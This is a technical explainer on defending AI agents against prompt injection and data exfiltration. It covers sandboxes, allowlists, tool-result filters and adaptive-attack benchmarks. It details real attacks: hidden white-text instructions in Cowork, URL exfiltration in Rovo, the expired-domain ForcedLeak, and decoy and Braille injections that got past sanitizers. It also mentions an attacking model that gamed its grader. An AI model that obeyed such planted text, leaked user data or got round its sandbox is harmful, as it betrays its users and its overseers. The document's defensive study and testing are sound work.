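Claude Code launched with a simpler defense, which was to ask the user before writing a file, running a command or using the network. It could read files without asking. Anthropic later found that users approved about 93% of these requests. A high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean users were careless, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. But Anthropic also reports that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, although they also interrupted the agent more.

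Anthropic then added the sandbox, which lets commands read files and write within the project folder without asking the user, but denies them network access by default. This cut permission prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks were stopped, but fewer prompts can help users catch attacks, because users have more attention for each request and the remaining requests are more likely to involve something outside the sandbox's limits.

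NVIDIA's red team adds that software should never remember an approval, because an attacker can reuse it later. Few products follow this advice. Claude Code offers a "don't ask again" option that keeps a site on the allowlist in future sessions, and OpenShell keeps an approved destination until someone deletes the sandbox.

Anthropic's phishing exercise illustrates why a fixed boundary matters. An employee pasted in a prompt that led Claude to send out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A filter on fetched web pages and documents would not have caught the attack, because it came through the user. The model's own defenses depend heavily on what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic notes that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

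A network block would have stopped the theft in every run, whatever Claude believed about the request. Making the credentials file unreadable would also have worked, and neither measure requires anyone to recognize the attack.

### Testing the restrictions

A developer should test a sandbox by trying to send something out of it. In NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy*, the tester creates an OpenShell sandbox with no allowed destinations and uses `curl`, a common command for making web requests, to fetch a page from GitHub's API. The proxy blocks the request, and a log outside the sandbox records the attempt. The tester then adds a read-only rule for GitHub. The same request now succeeds, but an attempt to create an issue fails, and the log shows what the proxy rejected. The example sets the rule to `enforce`. In the default audit mode, the proxy would have forwarded the request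 to create an issue.

In Claude Code, the tester has to ask Claude to run the commands. Commands that a person types directly into the session usually run outside the sandbox, so they don't test what the agent can do.

Passing this basic test leaves several common gaps unexamined. A fuller test would also include the following:

- Contact an unlisted site while ignoring the proxy settings.
- Look up a made-up name under a domain the tester controls, and check whether the domain's name server receives the query.
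- Repeat the attempt through every other tool, including web fetching, connectors and anything that displays images.
- Start the agent on a machine where the sandbox cannot run, and see whether it refuses to work or carries on without protection.
- After a refusal, check whether the agent can retry outside the sandbox.
- Upload a harmless file to a permitted site using a credential from a second account.

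In Claude Code, Claude can ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. The user normally has to approve this, but a standing rule that allows `curl` also lets it run outside the sandbox without a prompt. A stricter setting disables the retry, but some common tools, including Docker, don't work in the sandbox, so developers have to exempt them by name. Each exempted command runs with the user's full access.

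### How files left Claude Cowork through an approved domain

The test with a second account comes from a real leak. Cowork's code runs in a virtual machine that can contact only a short list of domains. The list included Anthropic's API, because the product cannot work without it. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated an attack through the API two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. Willison (2026) covered the disclosure on January 14 under the same title.

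In the demonstration, a user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential real estate files. The user also uploads a Word document from the internet that appears to contain instructions for analyzing such files but also contains an injection in one-point white text. When the user asks for an analysis, Claude reads the document and follows the hidden instructions. It uploads the largest available file to Anthropic's file storage service using the attacker's API key, which is included in the injection, so the file arrives in the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork doesn't ask the user for approval at any point.

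The proxy worked as designed. It let the request through because Anthropic's API was on its list of allowed destinations, and it did not check whose account would receive the file. Keeping the user's credentials out of the virtual machine did not help either, because the attacker had supplied their own.

PromptArmor carried out this attack against Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, it manipulated Claude Opus 4.5, which is harder to hijack, into sending out customer records by the same route. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying flaw in Anthropic's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

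Anthropic's fix was a second proxy that intercepts traffic to its API and passes only requests that carry the session's own token, a temporary credential issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. An agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might therefore be able to tamper with the proxy.

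Anthropic used to treat the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now recommends treating each entry as permission to use every function available at that domain. For example, allowing `api.anthropic.com` had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. The same applies to any site where strangers can hold accounts, including code hosts, storage services and document-sharing sites. A developer who adds one should ask which account will receive the data and whether the proxy can identify that account.

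The case also weakens the claim in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* that sandboxing in Claude Code leaves even a successful injection "fully isolated". The company's current documentation describes the sandbox as a way to reduce risk, not a complete boundary. According to Anthropic, standard components such as the software that runs virtual machines held up in all of its products, but the allowlist proxy it had written itself failed.

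An account check does not help when the permitted destination is public, like the issue comments that the triage agent posts. GitHub's Agentic Workflows deals with this by holding back everything the agent writes until it has finished. Ordinary code then removes anything that looks like a secret and publishes the rest. This can catch a credential in a familiar format, but not a paraphrased secret.

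### A misleading switch and a lapsed domain

Atlassian's AI agent, Rovo, leaked data because a setting did less than its name suggested. Rovo can search a company's project tickets and internal documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an uploaded file with hidden instructions for Rovo to add text from these tickets and documents to the end of a URL on the attacker's site, then open that URL.

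The attack worked even when an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organization. That setting removed the search tool but left the tool that opens search results, and that tool would open any address the agent composed. A user who returned to the conversation saw ordinary ticket suggestions and no trace of the theft. PromptArmor reported the flaw on May 23 and published its findings more than two months later, when Rovo was still vulnerable. A default-deny network rule would have blocked the request whichever tool made it.

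Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, had an allowlist, but one entry was out of date. In an attack named ForcedLeak, the security company Noma targeted Salesforce's Agentforce agents. An attacker submitted a sales inquiry through a public web form, with instructions in the description field. When an employee later asked the agent about the inquiry, the agent put customers' email addresses into the URL of an image, which the employee's browser loaded.

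Salesforce restricted which sites its pages could load images from, but Willison (2025) noted that the permitted sites still included `my-salesforce-cms.com`, a domain whose registration Salesforce had let expire. Noma's researchers bought the domain for about five dollars, according to O'Reilly, and received the data there. Noma, as quoted by Salesforce Ben, describes the expired domain as "a trusted exfiltration channel".

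Noma reported the vulnerability to Salesforce on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce deployed its main fix on September 8, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Salesforce had recovered the domain and begun blocking its agents from sending output to addresses not on a trusted list. The fix was another allowlist, and it will also need maintenance because a listed domain can change owners. Someone has to check regularly that each domain still belongs to the organization the team meant to trust.

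### Harm that sends nothing out

Even if outbound blocking is perfect, a hijacked agent can still damage whatever it can reach inside the sandbox. In Cowork, this means the folder the user has shared. Anthropic lets users share a folder as read-only, or in a mode that permits changes but not deletion. An agent that can edit a file can still ruin its contents, so the user also needs a backup the agent cannot reach. Codex also protects a software project's saved history by making the folder that contains it read-only by default.

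OpenAI's *Agent internet access* warns that an injection can make a coding agent introduce vulnerable code as well as leak data. For example, the agent might weaken a password check while fixing an unrelated bug, without sending data to anyone. If the team accepts the change, the flawed code later runs on the team's servers, where the agent's sandbox and allowlist no longer apply, and the attacker can use the flaw to break in. The main protection is careful review before the change goes live, but approval fatigue can affect code reviewers too.

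Fixed limits can reduce this kind of damage even though they don't assess the quality of the agent's work. GitHub's Agentic Workflows lets a developer specify which kinds of change an agent may propose and how many. An agent limited to three pull requests cannot send a project's maintainers hundreds of them, but one of the three could still contain a security flaw. In O'Reilly's business example, ordinary code rejects any invoice above $50,000, regardless of why the agent approved it, but an attacker could still get a false invoice for $9,000 through.

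Poisoned memory can carry an attack into later sessions. NVIDIA's red team worries most about files that an agent loads automatically, such as standing instructions and hooks, because hooks often run outside the sandbox. It recommends that only a person editing by hand be able to change these files. Claude Code's sandbox prevents commands from writing to many of them, even when the user has made the surrounding folder writable. Deleting and rebuilding the sandbox on a schedule removes whatever else earlier sessions left behind. But a developer cannot lock or erase an agent's saved notes without making them useless, because the agent must be able to write them and they must last between sessions.

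An agent needs no special access to write a false summary. Suppose a stranger proposes a malicious change to the triage agent's repository and puts an injection in the description. The agent reports that the change is safe, and a maintainer merges it. The agent has not contacted a forbidden site, read a credential or altered a file. A network rule cannot help, because the summary goes to the person who asked for it. NVIDIA's red team excludes manipulated output from its guidance and treats it as the user's responsibility.

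## Filtering tool results before the model reads them

A false summary, like the other harms that a network rule can't stop, starts when the model follows planted text, so developers have to deal with the text itself to prevent it. The most direct way is to filter each tool result before the program around the model adds it to the prompt. This works with any model and needs no retraining.

### What a filter can see

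The proxy that enforces an allowlist could also inspect incoming traffic. If it decrypts that traffic, it can search pages for known attacks. But it doesn't have access to the user's request. When a README contains an instruction to run an install command, the proxy can't check whether the user wants to install the project or only read a summary of it. Text that is already on the computer, such as a file on disk or the agent's saved notes, doesn't pass through the proxy.

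A filter at the tool boundary, where a tool hands its result to the agent, has access to more information: the user's task, the tool call and the result in the form the model will receive, including any hidden parts of a page that the fetching tool has kept. In Claude Code and Claude Cowork, tool calls pass through proxies at this boundary. The proxies enforce network and file rules and can also inspect the results that tools return. Inspection adds a delay, but Anthropic advises developers to scan the output of any tool that uses the network as rigorously as they would scan a web page, and notes that a small, fast model can do the scanning.

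Both filters can only estimate how the model will interpret the text. A filter that scans static text can also miss content that the agent decodes later, as SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports.

### Detectors

A detector is a classifier that flags or drops a tool result that appears to contain an injection. Many are small language models trained on examples of malicious and harmless text. The detector scores each result, and the program drops any result with a score above a threshold.

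*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested a widely used detector of this type on an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, the detector cut the attack success rate from 57.7% to 8.0%, but clean utility fell from 83.0% to 41.5%. The paper also added data-stealing attacks to τ-bench, a benchmark of conversations in which an agent uses tools to help a customer. The detector stopped every attack there, but clean utility fell from 51.7% to 6.9%.

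The clean runs contained no attacks, so these losses probably came from the detector dropping harmless results. Dropping a whole result can also discard information the agent needs. A bank statement with one suspicious line, for example, may be the only source of the figures for a task. Some of the text that looks most like an injection is also useful guidance that the agent should follow.

A developer can pass a flagged result on with a warning instead of blocking it. A false alarm then does little harm, because the agent still has the data. But in a real attack, the attacker's text also reaches the model, and the defense works only if the model heeds the warning.

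### Sanitizers

A sanitizer removes suspected injections from a tool result and keeps the rest. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built one from an ordinary language model and a short prompt. The prompt contains the user's task, the tool result, and instructions to remove anything that would have the agent do something unrelated to the task, keep the original format, and give a reason for each change. They used the same prompt for every model and benchmark they tried.

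The sanitizer reads the attacker's text, so an injection can fool it too. But because it has no tools, a fooled sanitizer can't send an email or make a payment. The worst it can do is pass harmful or altered text to the agent.

PromptArmor (the published defense, not the security company of the same name) asks a model to identify the injection, then removes it using approximate text matching. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' sanitizer has a model write out the whole result again without the injection, which is slow. With GPT-4o, AgentDojo's clean tasks took 511 seconds without a defense and 1,697 seconds with the sanitizer. The model could also change a figure while copying a document.

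### Parsers

A parser passes the model only the fields that a task needs. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) observe in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* that tools return too much data. An agent that needs one email address may call a tool that also returns the contact's phone number, street address and a free-text comment, and an attacker could easily put an injection in the comment.

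The parser works in two steps. Before the agent calls a tool, a model states what data it expects, in what format, and what values would make sense. An age, for example, should be a number between 0 and 120. After the tool runs, a model extracts the data that fits this description and discards everything else. If the agent expected an age, an instruction to forward the user's email would be discarded because it isn't a number in that range.

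This fails when the agent needs a long piece of text, such as an email to summarize. Yu and colleagues add a second check for these cases. They show the text to a model, and if the model responds with a tool call, they either reject the text or ask the model to remove the words that triggered the call. This check shows more directly than a classifier how a model responds to the text, although the agent will read it in a different context.

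The most effective of three standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 26.5% of the time against OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b without a defense. The parser reduced this to 4.5%, and adding the trigger check reduced it to 0.5%. Clean utility fell from 61.9% to 54.6% with the parser and to 48.5% with both. The loss was larger with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, where using both cut clean utility from 83.5% to 45.4%. Yu and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, which reasons at greater length, more often mistook ordinary data for a trigger and deleted it.

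A parser also can't check whether a value in a valid field is true. If a user asks an agent to pay Doctor John, and a planted line gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's, the parser extracts that address because it is well-formed. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say AgentDojo does little to test for it.

A parser could check only part of what the issue-triage agent reads. The agent could receive an issue's number, author and labels as fields with strict formats, which ordinary code could check without a model. But the agent also has to read the issue's description, which can contain any text.

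### Which products inspect tool results

At least three large vendors offer filters on tool results, and only one of the three has made its filter a default.

| Product | What it does with a suspicious result | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | Passes it on with a warning | Yes, on individual and Team plans since August 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | Blocks it | No; the feature is in preview, and a developer has to configure it |
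| Google Cloud's Model Armor | Blocks it, if the developer chooses that setting | No; a developer has to enable it for each project |

In auto mode, automated checks replace most of Claude Code's approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that scans tool results, such as file contents, web pages and command output. When a result looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning for the model to distrust it and return to the user's request. A separate classifier then checks the agent's actions, so an attack has to get past both. The classifier receives the user's messages and the tool calls but never the tool results, so planted text can't reach it directly.

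Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the attacks were a fixed set that the testers had developed against an older model. Even without auto mode, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the test could show little about what the filter added. Later that month, Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) relayed Johann Rehberger's report of an attack that gets past auto mode.

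Microsoft's detector, Prompt Shields, looks for hidden instructions in documents, emails and web pages. To use it on an agent's tool results, a developer has to add the tool response as a checkpoint in the agent's guardrail, which is a named set of filters. Microsoft warns that an agent's guardrail replaces the one on its model. If the agent's guardrail leaves out tool responses, they won't be scanned, even if the model's guardrail covers them.

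To deal with false alarms, Microsoft suggests recording suspicious text without blocking it, or exempting trusted sources. Its documentation lists the record-only option for models but not for agents. Exempting a trusted source such as GitHub would also exempt issues that strangers file there.

Model Armor can inspect both the calls and the responses of Google's own MCP tools. According to Google Cloud, it doesn't scan several other kinds of message, including the list of available tools and their descriptions. The sample command in Google's guide turns on filters for malicious links and dangerous content but has no setting for the injection filter, so a developer who copies it should check that the injection filter is also on. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* list a 10,000-token limit for the injection filter as of July 2025, which a long web page or log file can exceed.

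### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, because most of what an agent reads is harmless. Suppose that 1 in every 10,000 tool results contains an injection, and that a detector catches 99% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of harmless results. In a million results, 100 contain an injection, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless results, which is about 100 false alarms for each injection it catches.

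In general, if a share *p* of results contains an injection, and the detector has a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of its alarms that are real is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

In the example, just under 1% of alarms are real. Catching every attack instead of 99% of them would barely change that share. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help more, but it would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 for half of the alarms to be real.

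If a person has to review each alarm, approval fatigue returns. If the program drops flagged results automatically, the agent loses data. Assuming the errors are independent, an agent that reads 100 harmless results during a task would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) of losing at least one.

One way to reduce false alarms is to run a quick check that flags anything doubtful, then a slower, more thorough check on whatever was flagged. Anthropic does this in the classifier that checks Claude Code's actions. On 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees, the quick check wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the second check reduced that to 0.4%. But the share of simulated data thefts that got through rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. Anthropic gives no such figures for the probe that scans tool results. If a detector of incoming text had the same 0.4% false-alarm rate, the illustrative example would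 still produce about 40 false alarms for each attack caught.

Benchmarks tend to hide the problem of false alarms because attacks are common in them. AgentDojo has nearly ten times as many attack cases as user tasks run without an attack, so it gives a much better measure of how often a filter catches attacks than of how often it raises a false alarm.

### A filter on each side of one agent

Bhagwatkar and colleagues' main experiment compares the sanitizer, an inbound filter, with an outbound filter on the same agent. The outbound filter, which they call a minimizer, is a language model that edits each tool call before it reaches the tool. The minimizer receives the user's task, a description of the tool and the data the agent is about to send, and removes anything the tool does not need, especially private information.

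They tested both on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using one of the benchmark's standard attacks.

| Defense | Clean utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Outbound minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Inbound sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Both | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

The sanitizer stopped every attack by itself. Adding the minimizer gained nothing and cost the agent another 16 percentage points of clean utility.

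The minimizer sometimes damaged requests that contained nothing private. In one task, the user wanted hotels in Paris and London within a budget, and the agent asked a tool for the prices of four hotels it had found. The minimizer reasoned that the user wanted highly rated hotels and replaced the four names with famous ones, including the Ritz Paris and the Savoy. The agent therefore didn't get the prices it had asked for.

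The sanitizer's effect on ordinary work is less certain. The paper's main results put its clean utility at 74.1%, but a breakdown in the appendix puts it at 67.7%. The appendix figures for the other three rows match the main results. If the lower figure is correct, the sanitizer reduced clean utility more than the minimizer did. Results varied by several points between runs, so it is clear only that each filter reduced the agent's clean utility by somewhere between 9 and 15 points.

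Bhagwatkar and colleagues looked at nine tasks that the agent repeatedly failed with the sanitizer in place. They attributed seven failures to the agent's mistakes and two to the sanitizer deleting something the task required. Those two deletions are hard to reconcile with the zero false alarms they separately counted on AgentDojo. Even if that count is right, the benchmark is too small to settle the base-rate problem. A tester would need about 30,000 harmless results without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000.

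### Why the inbound filter came out ahead

This result contradicts the idea that outbound control is ahead of inbound control less than it seems to, because the minimizer has little in common with an allowlist. It is a language model that judges whether content is private or unnecessary, and nobody has solved that part of outbound control. It doesn't check who will receive the data, and it edits tool calls instead of refusing them.

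Many of AgentDojo's attacks don't depend on private data. In one, the injected instruction is to send a colleague named Alice a link to the attacker's website, and that message contains no secret for the minimizer to remove. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the minimizer helped mainly when the attacker wanted personal details or other information irrelevant to the user's task. In the banking tasks, a fixed list of approved payees would have blocked any transfer to an unlisted account, however the attacker worded the injection, but it would not have stopped the agent from sending Alice the link.

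The injections were also easy for the sanitizer to detect. The standard injection appears between conspicuous tags, is labeled as an important message, and includes the model's name and an instruction to do something else before the user's task. Ordinary bank statements and hotel reviews contain nothing like this. A filter can learn to recognize such a block very reliably without being able to recognize injections in general.

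The sanitizer also cut the attack success rate from 56.1% to 0% on τ-bench and from 8.3% to 0.3% on InjecAgent, a set of simulated tool results that contain injections. On Agent Security Bench, however, 16.3% of attacks still succeeded, although the paper claims "perfect security" on all four benchmarks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues blame the 16.3% partly on attacks that look harmless even to a careful reader, and partly on how the benchmark counts success.

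### Flaws in the benchmarks

They found several problems that can make a defense look better or worse than it is. In some AgentDojo tasks, the injection replaces information the agent needs. When the user asks the agent to pay a bill, for example, the planted text overwrites the amount and the account number, so no agent could pay the bill even if it ignored the attack.

AgentDojo's scoring can also be too strict. In one task, the agent has to summarize an article and send the summary to Alice, and the benchmark checks that Alice has received exactly one new message. If the agent sends the summary and also the attacker's link, it fails the user's task as well as the security test.

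Correcting these problems raised the undefended agent's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%, in a test with a standard attack that names the tool the agent should use. On the original benchmark, the agent completed 68.0% of tasks under this attack with the sanitizer, about 7 points more than without it. On the corrected version, it completed 72.6%, almost the same as without a defense, so the sanitizer no longer seemed to help the agent finish many more of the user's tasks. The difference shrank partly because the new scoring gives credit for a finished task even if the attacker also succeeded. The sanitizer still stopped practically every attack.

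Agent Security Bench had a more serious flaw. It inserted the attacker's tool into the agent's plan, whether or not the agent had chosen it, and counted any use of that tool as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate without a defense fell from about 70% to 9.3%. The benchmark's measure of useful work was just as flawed, giving Meta's Llama 3.3 70B a perfect score for calling every available tool at every step.

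InjecAgent doesn't measure useful work, so a filter that deleted every tool result would get a perfect score. Its "enhanced" attacks, which add an emphatic order to ignore all previous instructions, worked less well on GPT-4o than the plain versions. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that recent models have learned to ignore such obvious attacks. They recommend using their corrected version of AgentDojo instead of the results of InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench.

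### A harder test on the Slack tasks

Fixing the scoring doesn't make the attacks stronger, so Bhagwatkar and colleagues also built a three-stage test. An attack moves to the next stage only if it has failed so far. The first stage uses a standard AgentDojo attack. The second uses seven templates that disguise the injection as routine information, such as a note from the user or an entry in a task queue. Some add a decoy, an obvious injection for the filter to remove while it misses the real one. In the third stage, a language model rewrites the injection up to ten times. It is told which defense it faces and receives examples of earlier successes and failures, along with feedback from the defense after each attempt.

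They ran this test on AgentDojo's Slack tasks against the sanitizer and PromptArmor.

| Defense | Standard attack | Added by disguised templates | Added by adaptive rewriting | Total attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0 points | 3.5 points | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5 points | 17.5 points | 30.0% |

The PromptArmor paper had reported an attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo. Most of PromptArmor's failures in this test came from the templates, which were fixed in advance. The templates also accounted for 12.5 points of the sanitizer's 30.0% attack success rate, so a better static test would have been enough to show that the sanitizer's perfect score depended on which attack was used.

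The Slack tasks are among the easiest in AgentDojo to attack. Without a defense, the standard attack succeeded in 60.6% of them, compared with 11.6% of the office workspace tasks, so the sanitizer might do better on other tasks. The attacker in the third stage also saw the sanitizer's explanations of what it had removed, which an outsider normally wouldn't. But an attacker with a copy of the filter could practice on it in private and try more than ten times.

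One successful attack planted a decoy and a fake request on a web page. The sanitizer removed the decoy, which was labeled as a prompt injection. It kept the fake request because of a tag attributing it to a verified user, and wrote in its explanation that the tag was legitimate. The agent then sent Alice the attacker's link.

In a separate trial, Bhagwatkar and colleagues took the standard attack, which the sanitizer had always caught, and wrote it in Braille characters at the end of a hotel review. Most of the other encodings they tried had failed. The sanitizer flagged the Braille as a possible attempt to hide something, but then translated it into English and passed the translation to the agent, which booked the hotel the attacker wanted.

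## Testing inbound defenses against attackers who adapt

The sanitizer that stopped every standard attack on AgentDojo let 30% of attacks through on the Slack tasks once the attacks changed. A developer who wants a comparable figure for their own agent has to run an adaptive test, and a weak one can be as misleading as a static test.

### Designing the test

The tester first needs a threat model, a description of what the attacker can write, see and know, and what they want. For the issue-triage agent, the attacker can open an issue and comment on it, and wants the agent to publish a credential or push code. The agent replies in public, so the attacker can also read its response to each attempt, which someone attacking an email assistant usually can't do.

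Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish between attackers who have the model's parameters, those who see the probabilities behind its output, and those who see only the output. They assume the attacker knows how the defense works, as security researchers have long done. This assumption is realistic here because anyone can download several of the best-known detectors and practice on a private copy.

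The attacker also needs a way to learn from failure. Nasr and colleagues describe a loop in which the attacker proposes injections, scores them, selects the most promising, and updates the method before the next round. When every attempt fails, recording only success or failure doesn't help the attacker improve, so in their automated search a second model also graded each attempt from 1 to 10. In one experiment, however, the attacking model learned to raise its score in ways that revealed nothing about the defense, so the researchers checked their attacks by hand.

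A test result also needs to include the attacker's resources. A 5% attack success rate after three attempts indicates a much weaker defense than 5% after three thousand. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power, because a defense that a cluster of processors can break in a day isn't secure in the way encryption is. A team with less money can still run a useful test if it states how many attempts it made, what feedback the attacker received, and which model wrote the attacks.

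Testers should report attack success alongside clean utility and utility under attack, and repeat every measurement without the defense. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini show why the undefended measurements are needed. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against this model, even with no defense, so all seven defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested with it also had a 0% attack success rate. Their adaptive search then succeeded in 75% of cases against the undefended model and in 47% to 81% of cases when one of the defenses was in place.

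A developer can run the test on a copy of the repository with fake credentials and the outbound restrictions switched on. If a hijacked agent tries to upload a fake credential and the proxy blocks it, the developer should still count this as a failure of the inbound defense. Otherwise, an ineffective filter will look effective because the allowlist stopped the upload.

If 300 attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar attempts would succeed. That limit doesn't apply to an attacker who invents a new approach, no matter how many attempts the tester makes. Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defense in a test doesn't prove that the defense is robust.

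### Twelve published defenses

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defenses. Ten address prompt injection, and two address only jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden material out of the model. Most of the defenses originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

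For agents, the team used 80 cases from AgentDojo's Slack, travel and office workspace tasks. A language model wrote new injections, using the results of earlier ones, for up to 800 attempts per case. When it faced a detector, it also received the detector's verdict and confidence score. These are the results for an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defense | How it works | Clean utility | Standard attack | Adaptive search | Median attempts before first success |
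|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as data | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI | Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor | Detector | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | Detector | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
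| MELON | Compares the agent's run with a second run on a dummy task | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard resisted attacks best of the detectors, but it cut the agent's clean utility by almost half. Nasr and colleagues doubt it would keep its remaining resistance if tuned to raise an acceptable number of false alarms. Protect AI's detector reduced utility just as much and stopped far fewer attacks. PromptGuard barely reduced utility, but it stopped almost no attacks.

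The last column, which excludes cases where the search never succeeded, suggests a more modest benefit. PIGuard raised the typical number of attempts from 13 to 46. That increase could matter if the system logged every failed attempt and someone read the logs, but it would make little difference to an attacker practicing on a private copy.

MELON relies on the attacker not knowing a secret. It runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarizing task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON treats the call as caused by the tool result rather than the user's request. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON in 76% of cases when it used no knowledge of the design. Full knowledge of the paper and the code raised that to 95%, so secrecy gave some protection, but not much.

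Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem either. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, which were most of what the scans of the public web found. A developer can reasonably install a detector for that purpose, provided nobody gives the agent more access because of it.

The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each participant wrote injections, watched the agent respond, and tried again. Participants and the automated search faced the same 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one participant succeeded in each combination, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

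The comparison favored the human participants, because a success by any of them counted and often hundreds tried each scenario, while the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search outperformed the other two. The search therefore did about as well as one skilled person, and people did better as a group. The group result still matters for an agent that reads public text, because many people can try to attack it.

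Often, only a tiny share of individual submissions worked. In a Slack task with PromptGuard, about 1% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini succeeded. A vendor could truthfully publish that figure even though the competitors had collectively beaten the agent.

### An attacker who sees only successes

Few real attackers can read a detector's confidence score or watch the agent's tool calls. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker with much less information. This attacker doesn't know which defense the agent has or exactly what the user will ask, and learns only how many times an injection worked. The assumption is plausible for many crimes. A thief who redirects payments, for example, can count only the ones that arrive.

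AutoDojo automates this attacker. In each round, a language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) reads the most successful injections so far, works out what might be stopping the rest, and writes one new injection. The program then tries it on several user requests that lead the agent to the same document, and records its score. The search runs for six rounds per target. It starts from injections produced by existing attacks, but the final injection has to be new.

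The table shows the prompt-level and filtering results most relevant to the previous section. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older, small OpenAI model, and was tested on 389 attack cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks. DataFilter is a sanitizer. For PIGuard and Protect AI's detector, the surrounding program removed only the sentences they flagged.

| Defense | Clean utility | Utility under adaptive attack | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
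|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 41.4% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 42.4% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 42.4% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| Protect AI | 47.4% | 45.0% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 34.4% | 0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 45.8% | 12.6% | 33.4% |

The defenses that did best against the static attack weakened the most under adaptive attack. The attack success rate against PIGuard rose from zero to 28.0% overall and 56.3% on the banking tasks. An agent with PIGuard also completed fewer of the user's tasks under adaptive attack than an agent with no defense. DataFilter kept nearly all of the agent's clean utility, but the attack success rate against it almost tripled.

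In the first three rows, the adaptive attack did slightly worse than the static one because the rules required its final injection to be new. A real attacker could reuse the old injection wherever it worked better, so the higher of the two figures is the one to plan around.

Giving the attacker more rounds raised its success rate against PIGuard only slightly, from 26.0% with two rounds to 30.8% with twelve. When Ma and colleagues let the attacking model see PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, its success rate fell to 23.4%. The model had concentrated on getting past PIGuard, and the agent was more likely to ignore the resulting injections. Keeping PIGuard's scores secret would not have helped the defender in this test.

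PIGuard's 28.0% here is compatible with its 71% in Nasr and colleagues' test because the two tests used different models for the agents, different tasks, and attackers with different budgets and feedback. Nasr and colleagues left out banking, where PIGuard did worst in AutoDojo. Ma and colleagues left out the office workspace because their agents often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. Each figure is a minimum for what an attacker can achieve in that test's setting, not PIGuard's true failure rate.

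Ma and colleagues ran each configuration once, so a gap of a point or two means little. The overall pattern also holds on AgentDyn, the harder benchmark, where the adaptive attack raised the attack success rate from 6.6% to 14.8% against PIGuard and from 21.4% to 36.6% against DataFilter.

A vendor could usefully train its detector on the injections AutoDojo produced, but the attacker could then run the same loop against the new detector. Defenses that restrict the agent's actions instead of judging the text did better in the same test, and the rate for one of them, Progent, hardly changed.

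### When the content decides the action

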